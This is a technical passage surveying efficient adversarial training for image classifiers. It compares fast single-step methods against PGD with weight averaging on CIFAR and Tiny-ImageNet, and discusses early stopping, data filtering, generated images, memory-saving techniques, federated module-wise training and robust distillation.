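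Every method trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, each for 100 epochs. All methods use the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size (128), image augmentation and label smoothing, and none may use extra or generated images. Pan and Yao hold back 1,000 training images (2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet) and keep the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on them. They repeat each run with three random seeds and report accuracy, training time and peak GPU memory.

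These are the CIFAR-10 results for the methods most worth considering, plus two slower or weaker ones for comparison. The ± figures are standard deviations across the seeds.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Time (s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 1.39 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 | 1.90 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 1.40 |
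| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 2.54 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 | 1.95 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 2.01 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 1.39 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 | 1.40 |

FGSM-RS-CS, from 2023, is random-start FGSM with an added constraint that is meant to make training converge more smoothly.

Pan and Yao do not name the GPU, so the times are useful mainly as ratios. It is safest to treat methods within about 10% of each other as equally fast, because LIET's own time differed by about that much between CIFAR-10 (2,605 seconds) and CIFAR-100 (2,344 seconds), although the images are the same size and the networks are almost identical.

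They also leave out the perturbation bound and the number of attack steps in PGD training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reuses the results and gives the bound as 8/255. The number of steps is harder to establish. PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as plain FGSM on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Counting passes gives a ratio of 3.4 for seven steps and 4.6 for ten, but data loading and validation take the same time in both runs, which lowers the measured ratio. Either seven steps or ten, the usual choice, is therefore possible. Anyone reproducing the baseline can check the setting in `common.yaml` and `method.yaml`, the two configuration files named on Pan and Yao's project page.

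### The right baseline includes weight averaging

On CIFAR-10, PGD training reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack without weight averaging and 50.49% with it. Fifteen of the 19 fast methods beat 44.33%, but none beats 50.49%. A paper that compares a new single-step method with PGD training without averaging can therefore report a large improvement that comes mostly from the averaging.

The paper describes averaging as common to every method, but one row reports PGD without it. Based on the memory measurements, that row is most likely the only exception, and the fast methods all benefit from averaging. Plain FGSM, FGSM-RS and N-FGSM each used 1.39 GB, the same as PGD with averaging, while PGD without averaging used 1.30 GB. The difference is about the size of two copies of the network's weights.

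Averaging improved PGD training by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. The size of the gain varies in earlier papers. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported sizeable gains on CIFAR-10, and its averaged network reached about 50% accuracy under 40-step PGD early in training. In *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022), averaging raised robust accuracy only slightly, and most of the improvement came from a penalty on inconsistent predictions.

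The gain from weight averaging probably depends on how severe robust overfitting is in the unaveraged network. In robust overfitting, test robustness gradually falls late in training while training robustness still rises. Choosing an earlier checkpoint avoids the fall, but the learning rate is still high at that stage and the weights are noisy. Averaging removes much of this noise and so produces a good early checkpoint, but it does not remove the overfitting. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) found that the averaged weights also lose robustness after the learning rate drops, so checkpoint selection is still necessary.

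Single-step training may gain less from averaging. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) added two existing forms of averaging to FGSM-RS, and robustness did not improve. The benchmark has no fast method without averaging, so it cannot be used to test this. It does contain evidence that averaging hides failures. Pan examined 11 collapsed runs out of 63 on CIFAR-10, yet few of the final scores are close to zero. Someone who uses a method from the table without averaging should expect more failed runs than the standard deviations suggest.

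### Rankings change on harder datasets

| Method | CIFAR-100: clean | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet: clean | Tiny-ImageNet: AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet: time (s) | Tiny-ImageNet: memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 57.62% | 26.90% | 48.07% | 19.77% | 28,573 | 4.56 |
| NuAT | 52.63% | 14.41% | 26.63% | 10.20% | 15,309 | 6.58 |
| LIET | 50.47% | 26.64% | 44.80% | 19.88% | 11,463 | 4.61 |
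| FGSM-PGI | 56.61% | 26.29% | 47.89% | 19.55% | 11,200 | 18.57 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 54.79% | 26.20% | 43.63% | 18.74% | 10,000 | 6.64 |
| GradAlign | 54.61% | 25.37% | 45.43% | 17.87% | 35,944 | 6.76 |
| N-FGSM | 53.22% | 24.86% | 47.50% | 18.79% | 8,163 | 4.56 |
| Free | 48.98% | 21.76% | 36.06% | 13.51% | 8,293 | 4.57 |

NuAT has the best robust accuracy of any fast method on CIFAR-10 but the second worst on Tiny-ImageNet, where only N-FGSM with the AAER penalty scored lower. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points. The weight of NuAT's nuclear-norm penalty may be the cause, rather than the method itself. Pan's loss contains the same penalty and recovered on both harder datasets once Pan reduced the weight from 4.0 to 1.0. NuAT may therefore work on a harder dataset with a better weight, but finding one takes extra runs.

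Two other methods that did well on CIFAR-10 had a similar fall on Tiny-ImageNet. GAT, a 2020 method that guides the attack with an extra loss term, dropped from 49.15% to 11.33%, and FGSM-PCO dropped from 48.52% to 11.24%. For the 20 methods that Pan and Yao's paper lists on both datasets, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.43, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Their description of the rankings as broadly preserved across datasets therefore overstates the agreement.

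LIET's 0.11-point lead over PGD on Tiny-ImageNet is too small to show that LIET is more robust. The standard deviations across seeds are 0.09 for LIET and 0.16 for PGD, so a few more seeds could easily reverse the order. LIET appears to have matched PGD's robustness in 40% of the time. PGD's half-point lead on CIFAR-10 is more convincing because it is about four times its standard error.

LIET achieves some of this by trading away clean accuracy, which is 3.3 points lower than PGD's on Tiny-ImageNet and 7.2 points lower on CIFAR-100. FGSM-PGI is only a third of a point less robust than LIET on each dataset and has much higher clean accuracy. That makes it the better choice on CIFAR-100 for most deployed models, which process far more ordinary images than attacked ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, its stored perturbations raise peak memory to four times LIET's, so it would not fit on a 16 GB card without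 changes.

GradAlign is hard to justify on any of the three datasets. Compared with PGD, it took 80% as long on CIFAR-10 and 26% longer on Tiny-ImageNet, and it was less robust on both. N-FGSM came within a percentage point of GradAlign's AutoAttack accuracy on all three datasets and took less than 40% as long.

### Where extra time stops paying

A method is on the robustness-time frontier if no other method is both faster and more robust. On CIFAR-10, five methods qualify: FGSM-RS-CS, FGSM-UAP (which starts its attack from a perturbation shared by many images), LIET, NuAT and PGD with averaging. LIET takes 13 minutes longer than FGSM-RS-CS and scores 1.35 points higher in AutoAttack accuracy. PGD with averaging takes another 74 minutes and adds half a point.

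Four methods are on the CIFAR-100 frontier. The fastest, N-FGSM with the AAER penalty, is 3.5 points less robust than FGSM-RS-CS and saves only two and a half minutes, so the useful choices are FGSM-RS-CS, LIET and PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-RS-CS is not on the frontier because N-FGSM is faster and just as robust. PGD is not on it either, and LIET is the slowest method worth running.

Pan's later method with weight resets would join the CIFAR-10 frontier between NuAT and PGD. On CIFAR-100 it leads PGD by 0.25 points, but this depends on tuning. The same loss averaged 26.10% with one pair of penalty weights and 27.15% with the chosen pair. Pan lists the sweep results as AutoAttack scores, so the choice may have favoured settings that happened to suit the test images.

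Among methods near the top of the table, the choice also makes little difference to which images are still classified correctly under attack. Pan compared 16 healthy networks on 500 validation images and found that largely the same images survived AutoAttack on each network, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.82. Switching between two methods with similar scores is therefore unlikely to protect a particular group of difficult images.

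### How far the results carry over

A PGD run in the benchmark takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations, about one ten-thousandth as many as the record CIFAR-10 run. The ranking is well measured for an 11-million-parameter network at that scale, but it could change for a larger network. WideResNets can collapse earlier in single-step training than a ResNet-18, so a method that was stable in all three seeds may fail on a WideResNet.

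The ban on generated images is reasonable because Pan and Yao want differences between scores to come from the training method, and they argue that hundreds of millions of generated images can blur the distinction between training and test data. But the ban also excludes the addition that helps most when compute is plentiful. Generated images reduce robust overfitting, so allowing them could shrink some of the differences between methods. Averaging should still help, since *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* found it useful even after additional data had removed the overfitting.

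Identical settings may not suit every method, and NuAT's penalty weight is one example. Teymourian and colleagues note more generally that several fast methods need retuning for each dataset and architecture, which uses up the time they were meant to save. The benchmark's times cover only the final run, not the search for settings.

The benchmark's ranking applies only to a perturbation bound of 8/255, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* that the loss of clean accuracy grows with the bound. The benchmark's 21 methods include neither theirs nor SORA, so the best current option could be missing from the tables.

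Pan and Yao helped design LIET, FGSM-UAP and two variants of FGSM-UAP, as well as the CR attack that the benchmark uses alongside AutoAttack. Nothing in the results suggests that they favoured their own work. PGD beats LIET on CIFAR-10, and the CR results are nearly always within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. But people tend to know the best settings for methods they invented, and LIET's margin over FGSM-PGI is only 0.10 to 0.35 points. The code is public, so another group could check whether tuning explains that margin by retuning both methods with the same number of trial runs.

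### Three worked choices

**Little time.** Six hours on a GPU as fast as the one in the benchmark is enough to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier three times with PGD, eight times with LIET or eleven times with FGSM-RS-CS. LIET is the best starting point, because a run takes 43 minutes and scores only half a point below PGD. If only half an hour is available, FGSM-RS-CS should reach about 48.6%. For 64×64 images, N-FGSM is the better quick option. It took 2.3 hours on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 2.8 for FGSM-RS-CS and 7.9 for PGD.

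**Little memory.** With 64×64 images and a batch size of 128, FGSM-PGI does not fit on an 8 GB card. NuAT, GradAlign and FGSM-RS-CS would fit with little room to spare, at 6.6 to 6.8 GB. PGD needs only 4.56 GB, the same as N-FGSM, because each attack step can reuse the memory from the previous one. LIET suits users who are also short of time, since it gives about the same robustness as PGD in 3.2 hours and uses almost the same memory. A user who needs better clean accuracy could choose N-FGSM, which scores 2.7 points higher than LIET on unaltered images but 1.1 points lower under AutoAttack.

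**No room for failed runs.** A team with one training slot before a regulatory review should use PGD with weight averaging. LIET and FGSM-PGI showed no sign of a failed final model in nine runs each, but even if the risk is the same on every dataset, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. PGD takes 74 minutes longer on CIFAR-10, which is reasonable for a method whose training attack is much harder to fool.

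The answer changes if the team can repeat a failed run and has a reliable test for failure. At 43 minutes per attempt, LIET would have a shorter expected training time than PGD unless more than 63% of its runs failed. This assumes that failures are random and a new seed can fix them. On an unfamiliar dataset, the settings may be wrong, as they apparently were for N-FGSM on the PathMNIST medical images. Two failed LIET runs and a successful third would take 130 minutes, longer than a single PGD run.

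## Training on fewer examples and for fewer epochs

The total compute for a training run is the compute per update multiplied by the number of updates. Fast training attacks reduce the compute per update. Training on fewer images or for fewer epochs reduces the number of updates, and this works with any attack. The easiest option is to stop training sooner, because adversarial training often reaches peak robustness well before the schedule ends.

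### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Madry and colleagues' PGD training on CIFAR-10, lowering the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end of the run, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. This decline, known as robust overfitting, takes many epochs, unlike the collapse of single-step training.

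The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ bound | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of a public model, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five epochs, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

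Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and their best checkpoints were worse. Larger networks also overfitted, although their best checkpoints were more robust. Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and two kinds of image augmentation on a PreActResNet-18. These runs finished with robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2%, against 53.1% for early stopping. Training with 500,000 extra images was the only method that clearly improved on early stopping, and its best checkpoint reached 59.8%.

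Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. At its best checkpoint, PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, above the 56.6% published for TRADES with the same architecture and test attack. TRADES had previously looked clearly better. Its published result also came from an early checkpoint, and robust accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained the network to the end.

The decline is sometimes smaller. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, MART, a ten-step method that puts extra weight on misclassified images, lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy under PGD-10 between its best and final checkpoints.

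### When to stop

A PGD-10 check on 1,000 held-out images can reveal a collapse and is also enough to find a good checkpoint. The checkpoint Rice and colleagues chose using such a set scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) similarly uses 1,024 validation images and 20-step PGD. Testing 1,000 images with PGD-10 takes about 2% as much arithmetic as a PGD-10 epoch on CIFAR-10.

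Keeping the best checkpoint improves robustness, but it saves compute only if training also stops early. Much of the robustness gain comes just after the learning rate drops, so a run that stops before then misses it. When compute is limited, it is therefore better to lower the learning rate earlier, then stop once validation accuracy has failed to improve for five or ten epochs. With 1,000 validation images, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a single lower reading is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen.

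In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), a 400-epoch CIFAR-10 run without generated images reached its best checkpoint at epoch 86, so stopping at epoch 100 would have saved three quarters of the compute.

### Filtering by margin

Some training images are so easy that the network learns very little from attacks on them. Li and Spratling (2025) found that many remain correctly classified after a perturbation about 30 times the bound. With the usual bound of 8/255, that perturbation would be 240/255, nearly the whole range of a pixel value.

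*Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* (Feng, Fan and Sun, 2025) uses this difference between images to reduce the training set. Its method, VDAT, calculates each image's vulnerability from a margin that estimates the image's distance from the decision boundary. It then filters the data so that adversarial training uses less compute on images far from the boundary.

Measuring the true distance to the boundary is hard in a deep network, so methods of this kind use a substitute. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) takes the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the others:

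$$d(x,y) = f_\theta(x)_y - \max_{k \ne y} f_\theta(x)_k$$

Suppose the scores are probabilities. A horse photograph that gets 0.98 for "horse" and 0.01 for "deer" has a margin of 0.97. If the scores are 0.55 and 0.40, the margin is 0.15, and a small perturbation may change the answer. If they are 0.30 and 0.60, the margin is −0.30, and the network is wrong before any attack. The 2024 paper uses the margin to give each image its own perturbation bound. A simple filter is to sort the images by margin and keep the lowest half.

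Computing the margin score takes one forward pass per image, but the score is meaningless for an untrained network, so the first few epochs have to use all the images. The margins also change during training and need updating. Keeping only the images with the lowest margins can hurt training, because some of them are mislabelled or unrecognisable. Keeping some easy images as well limits the damage.

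Feng and colleagues tested VDAT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and report that it is up to 76% more efficient than earlier fast methods, with better clean and robust accuracy. This could mean 76% less time, which would make VDAT about four times as fast, or 76% more speed, which would cut the time by 43%. The figure is a best case, measured by the method's inventors. A useful baseline for any filter is training on a random half of the data for the same number of updates, since a filter that does no better than random selection doesn't justify its extra passes.

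### Matching the full gradient

An earlier approach chooses images by their effect on the weights. A coreset is a small weighted subset that stands in for the full dataset. *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) and its successor, *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022), look for a subset *S* whose combined gradient is close to that of all *n* images:

$$\min_{S,\,w}\;\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i - \sum_{j \in S} w_j\, g_j\Big\|, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^*),\,y_i\big)$$

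Here $\delta_i^*$ is the attack's perturbation for image *i*, and $w_j$ is the weight of a selected image. There are too many subsets to check, so a greedy algorithm picks the image whose gradient best matches the remaining difference, refits the weights and repeats.

Coreset selection for ordinary training uses gradients at the clean images. For adversarial training, Danskin's theorem justifies using gradients at the perturbed images, because the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation. Gradient matching therefore has a clearer rationale than selecting examples by margin, but each round of selection requires attacking the whole dataset first.

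With PGD-10, one selection takes about as much compute as a full epoch. If the trainer keeps half the images and selects again every 20 epochs, the total is about 55% of the original compute. Selecting again every second epoch would use up the entire saving.

### Why generated images help, and why they take longer

Prach and Lampert prove that a robust classifier can need far more data than an ordinary one, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. In their construction, each example has many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule on the large features determines the label, and the tiny feature encodes the label directly.

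An ordinary learner can use the tiny feature to classify every example correctly. An attacker can set that feature to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the arbitrary rule that maps the large features to labels. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million possible combinations, nearly all of them absent from the training set. On average over the possible rules, no learner can exceed 51% robust accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

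Real images follow rules that are much easier to learn, but the theorem shows why extra examples can improve robustness even after clean accuracy has stopped improving. Generated images can supply those examples if the generator is good enough, and they also give the network less opportunity to memorise particular perturbed images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the best checkpoint with 20 million generated images came at the end of training, and short runs underfitted. Gaining the extra robustness therefore uses the compute that early stopping would have saved.

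Generated data does not always remove overfitting. On ImageNet, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts brought limited improvement, and they observed loss oscillations that led to overfitting.

### Picking a useful fifth of the extra images

Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, select extra images near the decision boundary without attacking any of them:

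1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and use it to label the extra ones.
2. Record the output of its second-to-last layer for each extra image, and group these vectors into clusters with *k*-means.
3. Calculate each vector's distance to its nearest and second-nearest cluster centres. A small difference suggests that the image is between two classes.
4. Combine images with the smallest differences with others from further away.

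The last step prevents overfitting to the boundary. When 20% of the generated CIFAR-10 images were kept, the best mixture had 40% near the boundary and 60% further away.

The table gives their results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. The extra images are either 500,000 photographs or one million images from a diffusion model. An epoch is always 50,000 images, regardless of the dataset's size.

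| Extra images | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours on one A100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 49.2% | 10.7 |
| All photographs | 200 | 58.6% | 28.5 |
| All photographs, stopped early | 100 | 57.6% | 14.3 |
| Random 20% of photographs | 100 | 54.2% | 14.3 |
| Selected 20% of photographs | 100 | 57.8% | 14.8 |
| All generated images | 400 | 58.4% | 61.0 |
| All generated images, stopped early | 100 | 55.9% | 18.2 |
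| Selected 20% of generated images | 100 | 57.2% | 19.1 |

The times include generating the images but not the 55 minutes for the ordinary classifier. The times for the two runs that stopped early are calculated from the time per epoch.

Compared with the full runs, selection cuts training time to a half or a third and loses 0.8 points with photographs and 1.2 with generated images. Each epoch takes as long as before, so the time saving comes entirely from running fewer epochs. With photographs, stopping the full run at epoch 100 gives almost the same accuracy as selection in slightly less time. With generated images, selection scores 1.3 points higher than early stopping.

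Selection still saves storage, and a variant also saves generation time. Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model for 26 minutes to produce images near the decision boundary, then generated only 200,000 images. This method reached 57.4% in 15.7 hours. At their generator's speed, 100 million images would take 16 days, so avoiding unneeded images saves more time as the dataset grows.

Results on other datasets vary in quality. On SVHN, keeping a selected 10% of the extra images lost only 0.1 points. On chest X-rays, a selected 10% gave 56% robust accuracy, compared with 53% for a random 10% and 58% for the full set. The labelled X-ray dataset has only about 170 test images, so the three-point gap between the selected and random subsets is a difference of about five images.

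### Starting with weaker attacks

A newly initialised network can't yet recognise anything, so strong attacks may be wasted on it. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first 20 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary training. Robustness rose within a few epochs of switching to adversarial training, and total time fell by about 17%, as expected from the number of passes through the network that PGD-10 requires. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.21%, compared with 36.23% for adversarial training throughout, and clean accuracy was 2.8 points higher.

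Robust accuracy stayed between 40.1% and 40.4% when the ordinary phase took at most 30% of the epochs, but fell to 39.1% when it took 40% and to 36.8% when it took 50%.

These baselines are weak, about eight points below even Pan and Yao's PGD-trained ResNet-18 without weight averaging. Much of the gap is probably because Wang and colleagues used ResNets designed for ImageNet, which shrink a 32×32 image to 8×8 before the first main block. They also compared final checkpoints, so some of the benefit could come from less overfitting over fewer adversarial epochs.

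Curriculum adversarial training gradually strengthens the attack during training. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it often improved clean accuracy but did not consistently improve robustness. It saves compute only if the early attacks use fewer steps. Raising the number of steps evenly from zero to ten would cut total arithmetic by about 43%, but using ten steps throughout and raising only the perturbation bound would save nothing.

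Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, constrain the adversarial loss so that the perturbation bound adapts to the network's progress during training. They report that this reduces robust overfitting and gives better control over the gap between clean and robust accuracy. An adaptive bound does not by itself reduce the number of passes, so the method is mainly a way to improve the result.

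For ImageNet, *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) takes staging furthest by fully pretraining an ordinary network before a short adversarial run. Starting from models pretrained on very large datasets improved robustness and clean accuracy by 7 to 8%. The billion-parameter transformer from 2024 was instead trained in stages that differed in image resolution, with most of the training on small images. Neither result isolates the effect of the schedule, because both models used far more data than ImageNet contains.

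### Half the data with a single-step attack

For example, a 100-epoch CIFAR-10 run might use a margin filter that keeps half the images. For each image, a PGD-10 update takes as much compute as 23 forward passes, a single-step update takes as much as 5, and a margin score takes as much as 1.

| Training | Average cost per original image, per epoch | Share of full PGD-10 run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, all images | 23 | 100% |
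| PGD-10, half the images, scored every epoch | 12.5 | 54% |
| Single-step, all images | 5 | 22% |
| Single-step, half the images, scored every epoch | 3.5 | 15% |
| Single-step, half the images, scored every tenth epoch | 2.6 | 11% |

The two savings multiply, because one reduces the compute per image and the other reduces the number of images. But scoring takes the same compute whichever attack is used, so in single-step training, scoring every epoch cancels two fifths of the filter's savings. If the filter scores images only every tenth epoch, a 32-minute N-FGSM run on Pan and Yao's hardware should take about 17 minutes. The savings from lower resolution would multiply with both of these.

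The savings from filtering and early stopping overlap. If training on the full dataset gives the best result after 60 of 100 scheduled epochs, a filtered run should be compared with those 60 epochs. If a filter halves the dataset but the network still needs the same number of updates, it has to train for twice as many epochs, and the filter saves no compute.

An ordinary first phase also no longer saves time when single-step epochs are filtered. An ordinary epoch on all the images takes as much compute as 3 forward passes per image, compared with 2.6 for a filtered single-step epoch. Some ordinary training may still be useful for producing the first margin scores.

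The effects on robustness are harder to predict. The filter is designed to keep images with narrow margins, and in Pan's experiments such images were among the first to fail when single-step training collapsed. A filtered single-step run might therefore collapse sooner, so it needs the PGD check after every epoch even if the same method was stable on the full dataset.

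## Working with little memory and small models

Training on fewer images shortens a run but does not help it fit in the graphics card's memory. The device that runs the finished model needs room for little more than the weights. For a ResNet-18, the weights take about 45 MB, while Pan and Yao's PGD training on CIFAR-10 peaked at 1.39 GB, about thirty times as much. A shortage of memory during training therefore needs a different remedy from a shortage on the device that runs the model.

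### What fills memory during training

| Contents | Size for a ResNet-18 with a batch of 128 | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 45 MB | parameters |
| Weight gradients | 45 MB | parameters |
| Optimiser statistics | 45 MB with momentum, 90 MB with Adam | parameters |
| Averaged weights | 45 to 90 MB | parameters |
| Activations and temporary workspace | about 1.2 GB | batch size, image size, depth and width |
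| Stored perturbations | 1.6 MB for one batch, 0.6 GB for the whole training set | number and size of images |

The activations, which are the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, take an estimated 1.2 GB, or about 9 MB per image. This estimate is the measured peak minus the other items. In a large pretrained model, the parameters account for more of the memory. With 300 million parameters and the Adam optimiser, the weights, gradients and optimiser statistics take 4.8 GB before any images are processed, and a weight average adds 1.2 GB. LoRA removes most of the gradients and statistics by freezing the original weights.

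The choice of loss can raise peak memory, although extra attack steps do not. TRADES and NuAT compare clean and perturbed outputs, so the weight update requires storing two sets of activations. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this kind of loss on small devices because it affects memory in the same way as doubling the batch size.

### Reducing the activations

**Mixed precision** stores activations as 16-bit numbers and keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. It would cut the ResNet-18 run to roughly 0.8 GB, and many cards also compute faster with 16-bit numbers. The main risk in adversarial training is that tiny pixel gradients round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction for those pixels. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass prevents most of this rounding. The scaling does not otherwise change the attack, since FGSM and PGD use only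 the signs of the gradients.

The bfloat16 format handles tiny gradients better but represents pixel values coarsely. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring values are 1/256 apart, so an attack step of 2/255 spans only about two of these gaps. Keeping the perturbed image and the first layer in 32 bits avoids the problem.

**Activation recomputation** stores the results of a few layers and calculates the rest again during the backward pass. This often saves more than half of the activation memory, but adds about one forward pass to every backward pass. Used throughout, it is more expensive in adversarial training than in ordinary training:

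| Compute per update, in forward passes | Ordinary | Single-step | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recomputation | 3 | 5 | 23 |
| Recomputation in every backward pass | 4 | 7 | 34 |
| Recomputation in the weight update only | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The last row is by far the best for PGD, but it requires another way to save memory during the attack, such as attacking the batch in groups of 32 images. The grouping does not change the result if batch normalisation uses its stored averages during the attack, because each image's perturbation is then independent of the other images.

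The weight update can also use smaller groups of images. Processing four groups of 32 and adding their gradients before changing the weights cuts activation memory to about a quarter of what a batch of 128 needs, with the same total arithmetic. The GPU may run less efficiently, and batch normalisation calculates its statistics from 32 images instead of 128. Updating the weights after each group is a bigger change because it requires adjusting both the learning rate and the averaging constant. An average over 2,000 updates covers five epochs at a batch size of 128, but little more than one at 32.

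### Training one module at a time on weak devices

When a network still does not fit in memory, software can move parts of it to a disk and back. Adversarial training repeats these transfers at every attack step, so they happen far more often than in ordinary training. Tang and colleagues found that with a fifth of the required memory, the transfers could take up most of the training time.

Their setting is federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and a server averages the resulting weights. The data never leave the devices, but a phone or sensor may have too little memory for adversarial training. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FADE*, addressed this by splitting the network into modules, so that each device trains only one in each round. FedProphet trains the modules in order:

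1. The server splits the network so that the weakest device can train any one module. A VGG16, an older convolutional network, needs 302 MB to train on CIFAR-10. Seven modules reduce this to about 60 MB.
2. Devices train the first module against PGD-10, with a temporary linear classifier attached to its output.
3. The server freezes the finished module, and the devices measure how far an attack can move its output.
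4. Devices train the next module against perturbations of its input features. The server sets their size from the previous measurement and adjusts it to keep the ratio of clean to robust accuracy steady.
5. Devices with spare memory and speed train several consecutive modules together.

If each module limits how much an attack can change its output, and the next module can withstand changes of that size, the whole network resists the original attack. In practice, FedProphet often trains with smaller feature perturbations than this guarantee requires, because full-size perturbations can lower accuracy or make training diverge.

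The tests simulated 100 devices with different mixtures of classes. Caltech-256 has 256 classes and images of 224×224 pixels, and the larger network for it is a ResNet-34. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, full memory | 79.74% / 56.76% | 46.56% / 19.76% |
| Small network, one fifth of the memory | 66.57% / 54.33% | 25.64% / 13.49% |
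| FedProphet | 77.79% / 59.22% | 45.04% / 19.74% |
| FedProphet without step 5 | 71.66% / 57.18% | 14.67% / 7.93% |

FedProphet nearly matches whole-network training, and it finished 1.9 to 10.8 times faster than whole-network training that used disk transfers. On Caltech-256 (last row), the method works only if some devices are strong enough to train several modules, so it would not suit a group of identical weak sensors.

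The comparisons within the table are more reliable than the absolute figures. The whole VGG16 scored 55.01% under AutoAttack, well above Pan and Yao's centrally trained ResNet-18. That score is surprising for an older network trained on scattered data.

### Why small networks gain less

A robust network has to correctly classify each image and every allowed altered version of it. This requires a more complicated decision boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent. *MMARD* (2025) notes that adversarial training usually adds less robustness to smaller networks.

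In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) looked for CIFAR-10 training images that a given architecture never learns robustly. They trained 60 models per architecture, using six methods and ten seeds, and evaluated each model at its most robust epoch. All 60 MobileNetV2 models failed on the same 8,979 of the 50,000 images. The number was 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so bad labels do not explain most of the failures.

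However, all 60 models classified 19,385 images correctly for MobileNetV2, but only 16,397 for the larger WideResNet-34-10. Many images that MobileNetV2 always misclassified are ones that WideResNet-34-10 gets right or wrong depending on the training method or seed.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to robustness among small networks. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) trained MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 with TRADES. MobileNetV2 reached 46.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-18 reached 46.46%, although MobileNetV2 has roughly a fifth as many parameters. It is therefore sensible to try a more efficient architecture before compressing a larger one.

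### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation trains a small student network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. Early versions without adversarial training seemed to resist attacks until Carlini and Wagner broke them with stronger ones. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) summarises the later view that robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation transfers it efficiently.

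Goldblum and colleagues put perturbed images into the distillation loss in 2020. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) credits this method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), as the first of its kind. Its loss is

$$(1-c)\,L\big(f_S(x),y\big) + c\,t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_T^{\,t}(x)\,\|\,f_S^{\,t}(x+\delta)\big)$$

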